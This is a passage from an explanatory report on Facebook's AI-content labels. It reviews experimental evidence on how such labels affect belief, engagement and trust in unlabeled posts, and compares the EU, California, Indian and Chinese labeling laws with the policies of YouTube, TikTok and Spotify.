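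Some creators may label everything to avoid the risk of a flag. The formula applies to them too, with p as the chance of a wrong flag. If p is 1% and the other values are unchanged, labeling a real photo in advance makes sense only if the label reduces views by less than 0.25%, so it isn't worthwhile for most people. For a photographer whose editing program writes a tag that causes Meta's software to flag photos three times in five, the threshold is 15%.

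## What AI labels do to the people who see them

A label can reduce a post's views only if people notice it and react to it. Meta's only public figures on noticing are from October 2024, when the label read "AI info", and the company doesn't seem to have released newer ones. Between 1 and 29 October, Meta counted more than 380 billion label views on Facebook and more than 26 million label actions, such as clicking to learn more, or about one action for every 14,600 views. The ratio was similar on Instagram, at about one in 16,700, but was about one in 310 on Threads, where labels were much rarer.

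### Whether people notice the label

In *AI labels reduce social media engagement*, Sørensen reports that Michael Wessel of Copenhagen Business School takes these figures to mean that only around 0.006% of users engaged with the labels. But that percentage is a share of views, and one person can account for hundreds of views. If three billion people used Facebook that month, each saw about 127 labels on average. If every action also came from a different person, about 0.9% of users clicked on a label, which is still a small share but more than 100 times Wessel's figure.

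Clicks are a poor measure of how often people read the label, because someone who reads "AI info" has already learned the main point and needs to click only for details. Views are also a poor measure, because Meta counts one whenever the label appears on a screen, even if the person is looking at the picture or scrolling past. The number of times people read a label on Facebook that month could be almost anything up to 380 billion.

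Wessel also argues that many platforms deliberately make their labels easy to overlook, and he describes Meta's as particularly discreet. The click counts can't show whether he is right, but there is some experimental evidence that people miss small labels. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) showed each participant a single post with a small banner under the image. Some participants wrote afterward that they hadn't noticed the banner at first, even though they had no other posts to look at. People scrolling through Facebook probably miss labels more often.

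### Belief in false posts

Wittenberg and colleagues ran two experiments with 7,579 Americans in October and December 2023. Every post contained an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had found misleading. Some participants saw the post without a label, and others saw it with one of several labels. They then did an unrelated task to distract them from the post before rating how much they believed the post's main claim.

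In the first experiment, an "AI-Generated" label lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the unlabeled group to about its 44th percentile. The margin of error ran from 0.03 to 0.24, so the true effect could be negligible or nearly twice as large. In the second experiment, telling people that AI had generated the image lowered belief by an average of 0.18 standard deviations. Rand, one of the researchers, had previously received research funding from Meta, and another, Wittenberg, went to work there after the study.

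A German experiment from April 2025 found a larger effect. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, showed 877 Instagram users twelve Instagram-style posts, mostly about politics. Half the images were real photos and the rest were AI-generated or AI-altered. Participants rated whether the event in each picture had happened. An "AI-generated" label lowered the rating of an AI image by 0.27 standard deviations, or about 9 points on a 100-point scale. The margins of error in the two studies overlap, so chance could explain the difference. It could also reflect the real photos in the German study, the country, or the 18 months between the studies, when people learned a good deal about AI images.

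Not every experiment found a drop in belief. *It Works When It Works* reports that labels on political images convinced people that humans had played less part in making them, but did not change how true people thought the images were. This happened whether or not AI had made the image, which is a problem for photographers whose work is mislabeled, because viewers tend to believe the label. The results may differ from those of other studies because the images were different. In Wittenberg and colleagues' posts, the fake picture was the evidence for the claim, so anyone who doubted the picture had reason to doubt the claim too. People have less reason to doubt a claim when the labeled picture only illustrates it.

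A label may do even less to make an argument less persuasive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. Participants rated their agreement with the policy before and after reading, according to PsyPost. The messages shifted views by almost 10 points, and the label made no significant difference, although most participants believed the label.

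Facebook's rule doesn't cover writing, but a realistic AI video can also contain an argument. A video of an invented doctor advising against a vaccine might still persuade viewers who know from the label that the doctor doesn't exist.

### Belief in true posts

AI images also accompany true claims. For one experiment, *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) paired an AI-generated image with the true news that Lady Gaga would appear in the second season of *Wednesday*. Ideally, a label on such a post would make people doubt the image but not the news.

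*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* describes two experiments in which 11,044 people evaluated political news posts. Labels made AI images seem less authentic, as intended, but they also lowered belief in the posts and willingness to share them, even when the claims were true.

In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) showed headlines to 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Labeling a headline "AI-generated" lowered its perceived accuracy whether it was true or false, and whether a person or an AI had written it. Participants assumed that AI had produced the whole article, but they didn't take the label to mean "false". The Swiss Times' *People distrust AI-generated headlines* adds Gilardi's explanation that readers imagine no human supervised the work.

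A British experiment, *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), suggests that labels do limited damage to true content. An AI label on an article about a policy made the article seem less accurate and readers less interested in the policy, but it did not significantly change their support for the policy or their general worry about misinformation. The label reduced perceived accuracy less when the researchers first drew participants' attention to the use of AI in writing, so the effect may fade as people get used to AI.

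If a label lowers belief in true and false posts by the same amount, it doesn't help people tell them apart. It makes their beliefs more accurate overall only if most labeled posts are false. That may be true of AI pictures of wars and disasters, but a local council that illustrates a genuine flood warning with an AI-made picture would lose some credibility for no good reason. Facebook adds to this problem by placing the label above the whole post.

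### "AI-generated" or "misleading"

A label can describe how an image was made or warn that it may deceive. Facebook's "AI content" label only describes how the image was made. Researchers have compared the two approaches, and the table gives their estimates, in standard deviations, of how much each label lowered belief.

| Experiment | Label | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|
| Wittenberg and colleagues, October 2023 | "AI-Generated" | −0.14 |
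| | "False" | −0.23 |
| | "Manipulated" | −0.27 |
| Wittenberg and colleagues, December 2023 | AI-generated and could mislead people | −0.34 |
| Pawelczyk and colleagues, April 2025 | "AI-generated" | −0.27 |
| | "Misleading" | −0.28 |

In October 2023, the label "Manipulated" had a significantly larger effect than "AI-Generated", but the difference between "False" and "AI-Generated" could have been due to chance. The combined label from December had the largest effect in the table. Its effect was, if anything, slightly smaller than the sum of the two messages' separate effects.

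The German study did not cleanly test whether wording matters, because the text under the "Misleading" heading also told people that the post contained AI-generated media. Both groups therefore learned that AI had made the image, and the additional warning changed almost nothing. Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest that people treat any label as a general signal to be careful and don't think much about the words.

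The gap was wider for text, where the "AI-generated" label had a third of the effect of a "False" label in Altay and Gilardi's study, according to The Swiss Times. "False" is a much stronger claim, and a platform needs a fact-checker to make it. Meta can apply "AI content" to millions of posts without checking whether any of them is true.

Wittenberg and colleagues found that participants rated the plainer labels, which named AI, as the most helpful for understanding how the content was made. Participants also said these labels helped them at least somewhat to judge whether the content was true, although the labels don't indicate whether it is.

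Vague labels may be the worst choice. *The paradox of AI content labeling* (Gong, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested clear, ambiguous and absent labels on 760 people using simulated versions of TikTok and the Chinese video platform Bilibili. Ambiguous labels made people more inclined to avoid the content than clear labels or no label did. Meta's retreat to "AI info" in 2024 could therefore have hurt creators more than a plain statement would have. The label "AI content" is clearer than "AI info".

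### Liking, sharing and following

Labels have less consistent effects on what people do with a post. A viewer can doubt a picture and still share it because it is funny. In both of Wittenberg and colleagues' experiments, the "AI-Generated" label did not significantly change how likely people said they were to share, like or comment on a post. The estimated effects on sharing were −0.04 and −0.07 standard deviations, with margins of error that include both zero and drops of up to 0.15 and 0.18. The three other labels in the first experiment did reduce intentions to share and like.

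Sherlock Communications' *How Are Audiences Reacting To AI Content Labels?* summarizes another experiment from 2025, in which labels helped the 911 participants recognize AI content without significantly changing how likely they were overall to like, comment or share. But Altay and Gilardi's participants were less willing to share labeled headlines, and *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports the same for political news posts.

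Sørensen describes two experiments with almost 700 people in which Seeger, Wessel and Lehrer found the largest drops. Participants saw identical posts labeled as human-created, AI-enhanced or AI-generated. The table shows how many percentage points lower emotional engagement was with the AI labels than with the "human-created" label.

| Type of post | AI-enhanced | AI-generated |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional, such as a travel influencer's sunset | About 24 lower | About 46 lower |
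| Informational, such as an explanation of a product | About 13 lower | About 27 lower |

These figures measure how people felt about a post, so a 46-point fall doesn't mean that likes would fall by the same amount. The experiments also assured participants that a human had made the human version, while a post without an AI label on Facebook carries no such notice. If that assurance made participants warmer toward the human version, the experiments overstate the effect of an AI label on Facebook.

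The gap between enhanced and generated content still suggests that a photographer whose photo is wrongly labeled as AI-generated loses more than one whose label accurately describes a small edit. Showing the notice after people had seen the post reduced the penalty for AI-enhanced content by about 13 points but made no difference for fully generated content.

Lau's *This Video Was Made by AI* describes a Chinese experiment with the opposite result. Its 479 participants looked at a screenshot of a TikTok video introducing a product. Those who saw a notice that AI had made the video rated its quality lower but were more willing to engage with it, possibly because AI content was a novelty. This is weak evidence that labels would help a Page today, because participants judged a still picture of a video and novelty wears off.

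Most of the evidence on how AI labels affect following is indirect. It comes from research on parasocial connection, the one-sided attachment people form to someone they know only through a screen. The study that measured this attachment also has the best data from a real platform.

### Engagement on real platforms

*Made with AI* (Carney, Riveros and Tully, 2024) compared reactions to TikTok posts from before and after the platform required disclosure of AI content. By 2026, Carney and colleagues had added eight preregistered experiments. The TikTok data covered 1,135,817 posts from 8,650 accounts, according to Science Says' *"Made with AI" gets lower engagement*. Posts with a disclosure got 7% to 8% fewer likes, and combined engagement fell by 7%.

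The experiments suggest why. People who saw a disclosure felt 14.5% less connected to the creator and thought the creator had put in 15.6% less effort. Carney and colleagues ruled out worries about quality and a general dislike of AI as explanations. When the disclosure named a tool that seemed to require skill, such as Photoshop's Neural Filters, the loss of connection disappeared. Facebook chooses the words on its label, but a creator could reduce this loss by describing in the caption the work that went into the post. People who feel less connected to a creator are presumably also less likely to follow them.

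The 7% estimate comes from a before-and-after comparison. Other things on TikTok may have changed at the same time, and creators who complied with the rule may differ from those who ignored it. The experiments avoid both problems because the researchers chose at random who saw a disclosure. Their results support the direction of the effect but can't confirm its size on TikTok.

Other field data show smaller effects or none. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025), by the European research group AI Forensics, found no statistically significant difference in engagement between labeled and unlabeled AI content on TikTok. *Labeling AI-generated Content on Short-Form Video Platforms* (Kuipers, 2025) analyzed 12,315 TikTok and YouTube Shorts videos and found some significant differences, mainly on TikTok, but a limited effect overall.

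These two studies compared different videos, and creators had added nearly all the TikTok labels themselves. If careful creators make better videos and are also more likely to disclose AI use, the quality of their videos could hide the labels' effect. For example, if their videos would have had 10% more likes than other people's but lost 7% because of the labels, there might be almost no visible difference. Carney and colleagues' before-and-after design deals with this problem better, so their estimate deserves more weight.

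The study measured likes and other engagement, but creators on Facebook care about views. If views fell by the same 7%, the loss would be just below the 7.5% at which the creator of the AI-made lighthouse picture should stop labeling. But people can view a post without liking it, so the loss of views is probably smaller, at least until the drop in likes affects recommendations.

The effect also varies between Pages. Science Says cautions that it might not apply to accounts where people expect AI. The Pages with AI-made veterans would probably lose much more than the average 7%, because they depend on the personal connection that a disclosure weakens.

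### Trust in posts without a label

According to a 2025 Pew survey that Sherlock Communications cites, only 12% of American adults felt extremely or very confident that they could tell AI content from human work. People who can't judge a picture by looking at it have a reason to rely on labels. They may also take a missing label as a sign that the picture is real, which researchers call the implied authenticity effect.

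The idea comes from work on fact-checking. In 2020 Pennycook and colleagues found that putting warnings on some false headlines made headlines without warnings seem more accurate. In their first experiment, this increase was about a third as large as the drop in belief that the warnings caused for the headlines carrying them. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) notes in its literature review that the effect persists even when researchers explain the labeling policy to participants. So telling Facebook users that Meta misses some AI posts might not prevent the effect.

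Pawelczyk and colleagues tested for the same effect with AI images in a German experiment. In the groups that saw labels, only three of the six AI images were labeled. People who had seen labels rated unlabeled images 0.057 standard deviations more authentic, about a fifth of the direct effect of a label. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* also reports, from a much larger sample, that partial labeling made unlabeled content seem more authentic.

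By contrast, *It Works When It Works* reports almost no overall change in how people saw unlabeled AI images. Two reactions seemed to cancel out. Labels on some images implied that the rest were authentic, but they also reminded people that AI images were around and made them more suspicious. Altay and Gilardi included a condition in which only half of the AI headlines had labels, and Wittenberg and colleagues cite that study as a counterexample to the idea that labeling some content makes the rest seem authentic.

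The effect is small where researchers find it, and some find none. Part of it is desirable, because people ought to trust real photos. Pawelczyk and colleagues saw a clear increase for real photos, about 2.4 points on a 100-point scale. For unlabeled AI images, the increase was 1.1 points, too small to distinguish from zero in a study of that size.

Even a small effect could matter on a platform that misses most AI posts, because it would apply to many more images than the labels do. In the German estimates, a label lowers an AI image's perceived authenticity by 9.1 points. Seeing labels elsewhere raises the perceived authenticity of an unlabeled AI image by 1.9 points if it gains as much as unlabeled images in general, or by 1.1 points if the separate estimate for AI images is right. The average change across all AI images, labeled and unlabeled, therefore depends on how many are labeled.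 The table gives a rough calculation of that average at three labeling rates that Indicator measured in March 2026.

| Share of AI images with a label | Average change if unlabeled ones gain 1.9 points | Average change if they gain 1.1 points |
|---|---|---|
| 14% (Instagram) | +0.4 | −0.3 |
| 33% (roughly TikTok) | −1.7 | −2.3 |
| 67% (LinkedIn) | −5.5 | −5.7 |

At Instagram's rate, labeling would leave people's trust in AI images about the same, or perhaps slightly higher. With the larger gain, labels do net harm in this narrow sense whenever fewer than about 17% of AI images have one. The calculation probably exaggerates the danger at low rates, because people who hardly ever see a label have less reason to infer anything from a missing one.

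It also treats all images alike, though unlabeled ones may be the most harmful. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) examined posts on risky subjects such as elections on four platforms, none of them Facebook. The deepfakes that experts identified had a median of 160,000 views, and only a third had platform labels. Someone who makes a fake to influence an election has a strong reason to avoid a label, and would benefit most if viewers took a missing label as a reason to trust the post.

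A label for real photos might help. Pennycook and colleagues found that marking some headlines as verified eliminated the extra trust in unmarked ones, presumably because readers then saw those as unchecked. Instagram's "Captured with a camera" label, which Facebook lacks, could have a similar effect if enough photos qualify for it.

Missed posts could also lead people to ignore the labels altogether. Many participants in the focus groups for *That's another doom I haven't thought about* expected to lose confidence in labels if they saw mistakes. Some would tolerate an occasional error, while others wanted none. A few said they would lose trust faster if the platform missed an obvious AI image, although software that reads metadata may be no better at catching obvious fakes than subtle ones. Participants were predicting their own behavior, which people often get wrong. Most still wanted labels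 after discussing the errors.

### From a survey to a Facebook feed

Participants in these experiments were paying unusual attention. Pawelczyk and colleagues asked about the authenticity of every image, which few people consider while scrolling through Facebook. If only a quarter as many people noticed the label on Facebook as in that experiment, and they reacted the same way, the average effect would fall from 0.27 standard deviations to about 0.07.

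Repetition probably weakens labels too. Wittenberg and colleagues showed people one unfamiliar label once, but they cite earlier research in which warnings became somewhat less effective as people saw more of them. Facebook users were already seeing billions of labels a day in 2024. That may partly explain why they clicked on so few, while Threads users, for whom labels were rarer, clicked almost 50 times as often per view.

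Labels may provoke a stronger reaction in a feed than in Wittenberg and colleagues' study, where participants saw only one post each. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* describes a study by Jakesch and colleagues, who told people that certain Airbnb host profiles were AI-written when humans had written all of them. This lowered trust only if participants believed they were looking at a mixture of human and AI profiles. Facebook users also see a mixture of human and AI content.

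The experiments also left out much of what people use to judge a post on Facebook. Pawelczyk and colleagues blurred the account names and removed the counts of likes and comments to isolate the label's effect. On Facebook, people who see a label may also see that a friend shared the picture or that it has 40,000 likes, and these cues can weigh against the label.

Most of the images in the main experiments on belief were political or misleading, but much of what Facebook labels is entertainment. A viewer who likes a picture of a cottage may hold no belief about it that a label could change. Wittenberg and colleagues call for tests with content that isn't misleading, preferably on real platforms.

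Age may be the biggest gap in the evidence. The average participant in the German experiment was 31, and only four of the 877 were 65 or older. Older participants tended to rate AI images as more authentic, even after the researchers adjusted for internet skills. The label seemed to work about equally well on the older and younger halves of the sample, but the older half was mostly people in their thirties and forties. Facebook has many users in their seventies, and the experiment can't show how a small label above a picture affects them.

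## Labeling laws and the rules of other platforms

The main AI labeling laws place duties on the companies that make AI tools, the people who post what the tools produce, and the platforms that host the posts, but none requires a platform to limit the reach of an unlabeled post. Meta makes AI tools and runs Facebook, so it can have duties both as a toolmaker and as a platform.

| Law | AI toolmakers | People who post | Platforms that host posts | Penalty |
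|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Mark AI output so that software can detect it, from 2 August 2026 (2 December for older tools) | Professional users disclose deepfakes and some AI text, from 2 August 2026 | None under this article | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| California AI Transparency Act, as amended in October 2025 | Add hidden marks and offer a detection tool, from 2 August 2026 | None | Read, show and keep provenance metadata, from 1 January 2027 | $5,000 per violation per day |
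| India's IT rules, as amended in February 2026 | Label output and embed metadata, from 20 February 2026 | Declare synthetic content | Large platforms ask for the declaration, check it and label the post, from 20 February 2026 | Platform can lose its legal protection for users' posts |
| China's labeling measures | Add visible and hidden labels, from 1 September 2025 | Declare AI content, from the same date | Check files and label posts, from the same date | Depends on other Chinese laws |

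### Who has duties under the EU's AI Act

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act contains two duties that matter for Facebook posts. A company that offers a generative AI tool (a "provider") must mark the tool's output in a way that software can read. A person or organization that uses AI to make a deepfake (a "deployer") must disclose that AI made or altered it. Content from before 2 August 2026 doesn't need a label, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

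Shortly before its labeling deadlines, the EU postponed one of them. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) gave companies with AI generators on the market before 2 August until 2 December to start marking their output, but it gave no extra time to people who publish deepfakes.

Meta makes its own generator, Meta AI, so it has the toolmaker's duty to mark the output. The marks must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable. Anyone can delete the plain text field that Meta AI writes into its images, so that field would hardly be robust enough by itself. The invisible watermark that Meta says it adds to photorealistic images would help if other companies' software can read it.

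Whether a creator has a duty to disclose a deepfake depends largely on whether they regularly earn money from the activity. Someone who makes one for purely personal reasons doesn't have to disclose it, even if they post it on social media. A Page that makes $600 a month from Facebook's payouts would therefore have to disclose an AI-made picture of a flooded street, while a retired teacher who posted the same picture for her friends would not. Facebook requires both of them to label it.

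The EU's AI Act may apply to people who live outside the EU. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a deployer who posts deepfakes on the globally accessible internet counts as authorizing their distribution in the EU. Read literally, that includes a professional creator in Chicago with a public Facebook Page. But the guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can definitively interpret the Act.

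Companies that work with agencies also need to know who the deployer is. A hotel that orders an advertisement and lets the agency decide whether to use AI is not a deployer. If the hotel's own marketing staff use AI to make the picture, the hotel is the deployer, and its employees have no separate duty.

Facebook isn't a deployer under the AI Act when it only hosts someone else's AI picture, and adding a label doesn't make it one. The European Commission "strongly" encourages platforms to preserve existing labels and marks and to help people recognize AI content, but a platform doesn't break the Act by ignoring this advice.

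The Digital Services Act, a separate EU law, comes closer to requiring labels from Facebook. Very large platforms must assess the risks their services pose to society, including to elections, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. The law's list of possible steps includes prominent markings on deepfakes and an easy way for users to identify them. The law doesn't require Facebook to label every deepfake, because Facebook could argue that other steps deal with the risk better. But a platform that did nothing about a serious risk could face a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

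Under the AI Act, national authorities supervise most deployers, so French authorities are responsible for a French creator's unlabeled deepfake. Only the Commission's AI Office supervises AI systems built into very large platforms, which should include Meta AI's features on Facebook. Besides ordinary fines, the AI Office can impose a daily payment of up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover to make it comply with a decision.

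### Deepfakes and the "reasonably mistake" test

The AI Act defines a deepfake as an image, recording or video made or altered by AI that resembles an existing person, animal, object, place or event and "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful". The Commission interprets "existing" to include anything that could plausibly exist, so an invented veteran can count. Its interpretation excludes elephants driving cars and a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower. An AI-made cat piloting a passenger jet therefore needs no label under EU law and probably none on Facebook.

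The tests differ more over who might be fooled. Facebook's test is whether someone could reasonably mistake the content for a real photo or recording. The Commission rejects the "average" person as the standard for deepfakes. If a creator can foresee that children, older people or people with little experience of AI will see the content, it may count as a deepfake if it would fool them. The house carved out of a giant pumpkin could then be exempt on Facebook because no reasonable adult would think it was real, but need disclosure in the EU because the Page has many followers in their eighties.

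The Commission also considers context, including where the content appears and what its audience expects. Deployers don't have to consider every place where a stranger might repost it. This helps a company that shows a deepfake only in a staff newsletter, but it's less useful to the owner of a public Page, who can foresee that Facebook will recommend the Page's posts to strangers.

For evidently satirical, artistic or fictional works, the law quoted in the European Commission's *Article 50* allows disclosure in a way that "does not hamper the display or enjoyment of the work". The maker of the video of a prime minister announcing a tax on dogs could perhaps disclose the use of AI at the end, if viewers can tell from the start that it's a joke. But Article 50 also requires disclosure by the time of first exposure, so waiting is risky. Facebook's reported rule has no lighter version for satire.

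The Commission gives more examples of small edits than Meta does. Removing a passerby from the background, correcting color and making cosmetic adjustments will often be too minor to create a deepfake. Erasing a former husband from a family photo is harder to defend as a minor edit, because he isn't a background detail. Context can also matter. Replacing the background of a product picture for aesthetic reasons may be harmless, while substantially changing the background of a news photo may mislead people about the event.

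EU law can cover ads that Facebook's rule doesn't, such as the furniture company's ad with an AI-made kitchen. If the AI makes the cupboards look better than the ones in the shop, the Commission considers the picture a deepfake, and the company must disclose it. Facebook doesn't require this of most advertisers. If the company photographs its real cupboards and generates only the room around them, EU law probably doesn't require disclosure either, as long as the room doesn't mislead customers about the product.

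Meta may add a label to the advertisement itself, but the company running it would be unwise to rely on that. People must be able to notice the disclosure without special tools or "performing dedicated actions". A notice that viewers find only by opening the three-dot menu doesn't seem to meet that standard. The same applies to ordinary posts when Meta puts the label in the menu because the file shows AI editing. A professional creator in the EU should add a visible label even if Facebook's software has already added a hidden one.

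AI-written text is a second gap in Facebook's rule. EU law requires a news Page to label AI-written posts about a flood unless someone takes editorial responsibility for them and a person has either reviewed their substance or exercised editorial control. A spell-check isn't enough. Facebook requires no label on the same posts if they contain no AI-made pictures, video or sound.

### The code that Meta signed, and the date of Facebook's rule

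The EU also has a voluntary code of practice on marking and labeling AI content. Section 1 is for toolmakers and Section 2 is for deployers. About 190 organizations had signed by the end of July 2026, and 266 had by 18 November. The European Commission (2026) lists Meta under Section 1, along with OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, but does not list Meta under Section 2.

That absence is weak evidence of how Facebook treats users' posts, because hosting a post doesn't make Meta a deployer. Section 2 would matter when Meta publishes its own deepfakes, for example in an advertising campaign. Meta has a legal duty to disclose those whether or not it signs.

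Signing gives Meta more predictable supervision. According to the European Commission's *How to sign the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026), enforcement for signatories will focus on whether they follow the code. Companies that don't sign must prove compliance another way and may get more requests for information. Signing doesn't create a legal presumption that a company complies, as the European Union noted when it amended the Act.

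Facebook announced its new rule on 2 December, the same day that the EU's extra time for older AI tools ran out, but Meta doesn't mention the law in the statements that Hutchinson and Harrison Dupré quote. The reason it gave was that people want to know whether something that looks real came from AI. The EU duty that took full effect that day requires toolmakers to mark their generators' output, which they can't do by limiting the reach of other people's posts.

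### California: what Facebook must show from January 2027

California's AI Transparency Act was first written for companies that make AI generators with more than a million monthly users. Since 2 August 2026, these companies have had to put a hidden disclosure in AI-made images, video and audio, let users add a visible one, and offer a free tool that checks whether their generator made a file. The law doesn't cover text, and it doesn't require the person who posts a picture to disclose anything.

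An amendment that California's governor signed in October 2025 requires social media platforms with more than two million monthly users to check content for provenance metadata that follows a widely adopted standard, starting on 1 January 2027. If reliable data shows that AI generated or substantially altered the content, or that a camera captured it, the platform must tell users that the data exists and let them inspect it. Platforms also must not knowingly remove the data if keeping it is technically feasible.

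These duties do fall on Facebook as a host, and they could require more than its current labels provide. Indicator's March audit suggested that Instagram wasn't reading C2PA data. If Facebook has the same problem, Meta will have to fix it by January. Facebook also seems to lack Instagram's "Captured with a camera" label, so it would need some way to show camera data.

The California law depends on metadata, so it covers different posts from Facebook's rule. An AI-made cartoon fox with an intact C2PA record needs no AI label under Facebook's rule, but in California the platform will have to tell users about the record. A creator who posts a screenshot of an AI-made flood must label it on Facebook because it looks real, but California's disclosure requirement won't apply because the screenshot has no provenance data.

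The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts separately. A single violation that lasted 30 days would cost $150,000, a negligible amount for Meta. The total could become large if a court treated every affected post as a separate violation.

### India: the platform has to ask, check and label

India amended its rules for online platforms on 10 February 2026, effective 20 February. The amended rules require more of Facebook as a host than the EU and California laws do. A social media platform with more than five million registered users in India must ask users whether their content is synthetic, use reasonable technical measures to check their answers, and prominently label synthetic content.

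Limiting the reach of an unlabeled post wouldn't satisfy this duty. If Meta detects a realistic AI video of a riot in Delhi, notifies the creator and stops recommending the video, the Page's followers can still watch it without a label while Meta waits for a response. Under the Indian rules, Facebook should label the video once it has established that the video is synthetic, even if the creator never responds.

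The Indian definition covers realistic depictions of people or events that viewers would probably be unable to distinguish from reality. It includes changes made with any computer tool, not only AI. The looped 2023 video of President Biden would therefore probably need a label in India, although Facebook's new rule seems not to cover it.

A realistic AI picture of an empty mountain lake shows no person and arguably no event, so it may not need a label under Indian law, although Facebook requires one. Routine edits such as color correction are exempt in India too, if they don't change the meaning of the original.

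India's rules set no fixed fine for a missing label. Instead, a platform that knowingly allows unlabeled synthetic content risks losing its usual legal protection from liability for what users post. Losing that protection could cost Facebook far more than California's daily penalty, but the risk depends on what Meta knew. The case against Meta would be weaker if its software had missed the post.

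### China: realism doesn't matter

China's labeling measures took effect on 1 September 2025 and cover AI-made text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes, even when no one could mistake them for the real thing. Chinese makers of AI tools must add a hidden label to each file's metadata and, in many cases, a visible label. Users, including hobbyists, must declare AI content when they post it.

Platforms have to use different labels depending on how strong the evidence is that AI made the content. If the metadata shows that AI made a file, the platform labels the post as AI-generated. If there is no such metadata but the user declares that AI was used to make it, the label says that the content may be AI-generated. If the platform has found only other traces of AI, it labels the content as suspected of being AI-generated. Facebook uses the same "AI content" label whether the evidence is strong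 or weak, so viewers can't tell from the label how sure Meta is.

The Chinese measures do not apply to Facebook as a host in mainland China, because the authorities block it there. But people elsewhere use Chinese generators, and the files they upload to Facebook may carry hidden labels that Meta could learn to read. The measures set no fines of their own. Officials punish violations under other laws, so the penalty for a missing label depends on which law they apply.

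### What YouTube and TikTok do about a missing label

YouTube and TikTok have long used tests similar to Facebook's to decide what creators must disclose. In YouTube's *How we're helping creators disclose altered or synthetic content*, the test is whether a viewer could "easily mistake" the content for a real person, place, scene or event. The platforms differ more in what they do when a creator doesn't disclose such content.

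| Platform | What needs a label | Who applies it | What happens without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | Realistic AI images, video and audio | The creator, and sometimes Meta | The post loses recommendations if Meta detects it, and repeated failures can affect the whole account |
| YouTube | Realistic content made or meaningfully altered with AI or other tools | The creator, or YouTube if the creator doesn't specify | YouTube adds the label if it detects significant photorealistic AI |
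| TikTok (late 2025) | Realistic AI images, video and audio | The creator, and sometimes TikTok | TikTok may label, restrict or remove the post |

YouTube introduced automatic detection in May 2026. According to YouTube's *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators* (2026), creators who think the software is wrong can change the disclosure in YouTube Studio, the tool for managing videos, apparently without waiting for a review. The label is permanent if YouTube's own tools generated the content or if C2PA metadata shows that it is fully AI-generated. YouTube says a label alone doesn't affect whether a video is recommended or can earn money.

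Letting creators remove labels themselves does less harm to people who have done nothing wrong. A filmmaker whose real footage gets an AI label on YouTube can remove it, while a photographer on Facebook may lose days of reach before winning a review. But a dishonest creator can also remove a correct label if the file has no C2PA data. YouTube doesn't rely entirely on creators' honesty, because it has warned since 2023 that those who consistently fail to disclose AI use may have content removed or be suspended from its payment program.

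YouTube also made its labels more prominent in May. On long videos, the label now sits directly below the player, and on Shorts it appears over the video. For animated, unrealistic or slightly altered content, the disclosure appears in the expanded description. Facebook makes a similar distinction by moving the label for edited content into a menu.

TikTok can remove an unlabeled post, whereas Facebook stops recommending it. Whether TikTok's rule is stricter in practice depends on how often TikTok finds such posts and how it responds. In November 2025 TikTok announced a control that lets people ask to see less AI-generated content in their recommendations, so a label also affects which posts people see.

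### Spotify and the case for showing people less AI

Spotify has gone further with AI personas, the invented performers behind some music accounts. It marks them with a badge, but by default it excludes even badged personas from recommendations. An account can therefore disclose that it is an AI persona and still lose listeners who would have found it through recommendations.

The policy makes sense if people want less AI content and not just more information about it. Viewers see a label only after the platform has shown them the post. Someone who dislikes AI pictures still has to scroll past every labeled one, and a Page can make hundreds in the time a photographer takes to get one good shot. The problem gets worse as AI content becomes cheaper to make, even if every label is accurate.

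Music shows why an AI persona might deserve different treatment from an AI tool. In the summer of 2025, the Velvet Sundown, a band with AI-made songs and pictures, reached about a million monthly listeners on Spotify. Many found it before the people behind it acknowledged that it was synthetic. A musician who uses AI to clean up a vocal is in a different position. When Spotify announced AI disclosures in song credits that September, it promised not to rank songs lower for having them.

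Labeled posts and labeled Pages both remain eligible for recommendations on Facebook. The best argument for this is that excluding them would discourage labeling. In the earlier lighthouse example, the Page lost an average of 7.5% of its views by leaving the label off, or 39% with the invented account limit. If Facebook stopped recommending labeled pictures, a labeled picture would lose the 50% of views that come from recommendations, so the Page would get more views without the label in either case.

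Better detection alone wouldn't solve this. Even if Meta caught every unlabeled picture immediately, the Page would have no reason to add a label, because it would lose the same 50% either way. A platform that excludes labeled content therefore needs either a harsher penalty for not labeling, such as removal, or a way to identify AI content without the creator's help. Spotify has the same problem if it depends on creators to disclose their AI personas.

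Neutral treatment of labeled posts also limits the damage from mistakes. A real photograph wrongly labeled as AI-generated may put off some viewers on Facebook now, but it would lose every recommendation if Facebook excluded labeled posts from recommendations. A town council that used AI to illustrate a real flood warning would also lose its recommendations, just when it needed to reach people who don't follow its Page.

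Meta has a commercial reason to prefer neutrality, since it makes AI tools and wants people to use them, but that doesn't make the incentive argument wrong. Saying that Meta's ranking software learns what people like doesn't answer those who want less AI, because the software mostly measures what holds their attention. Someone may stop to examine a strange AI picture, or write an angry comment under it, without wanting to see more.

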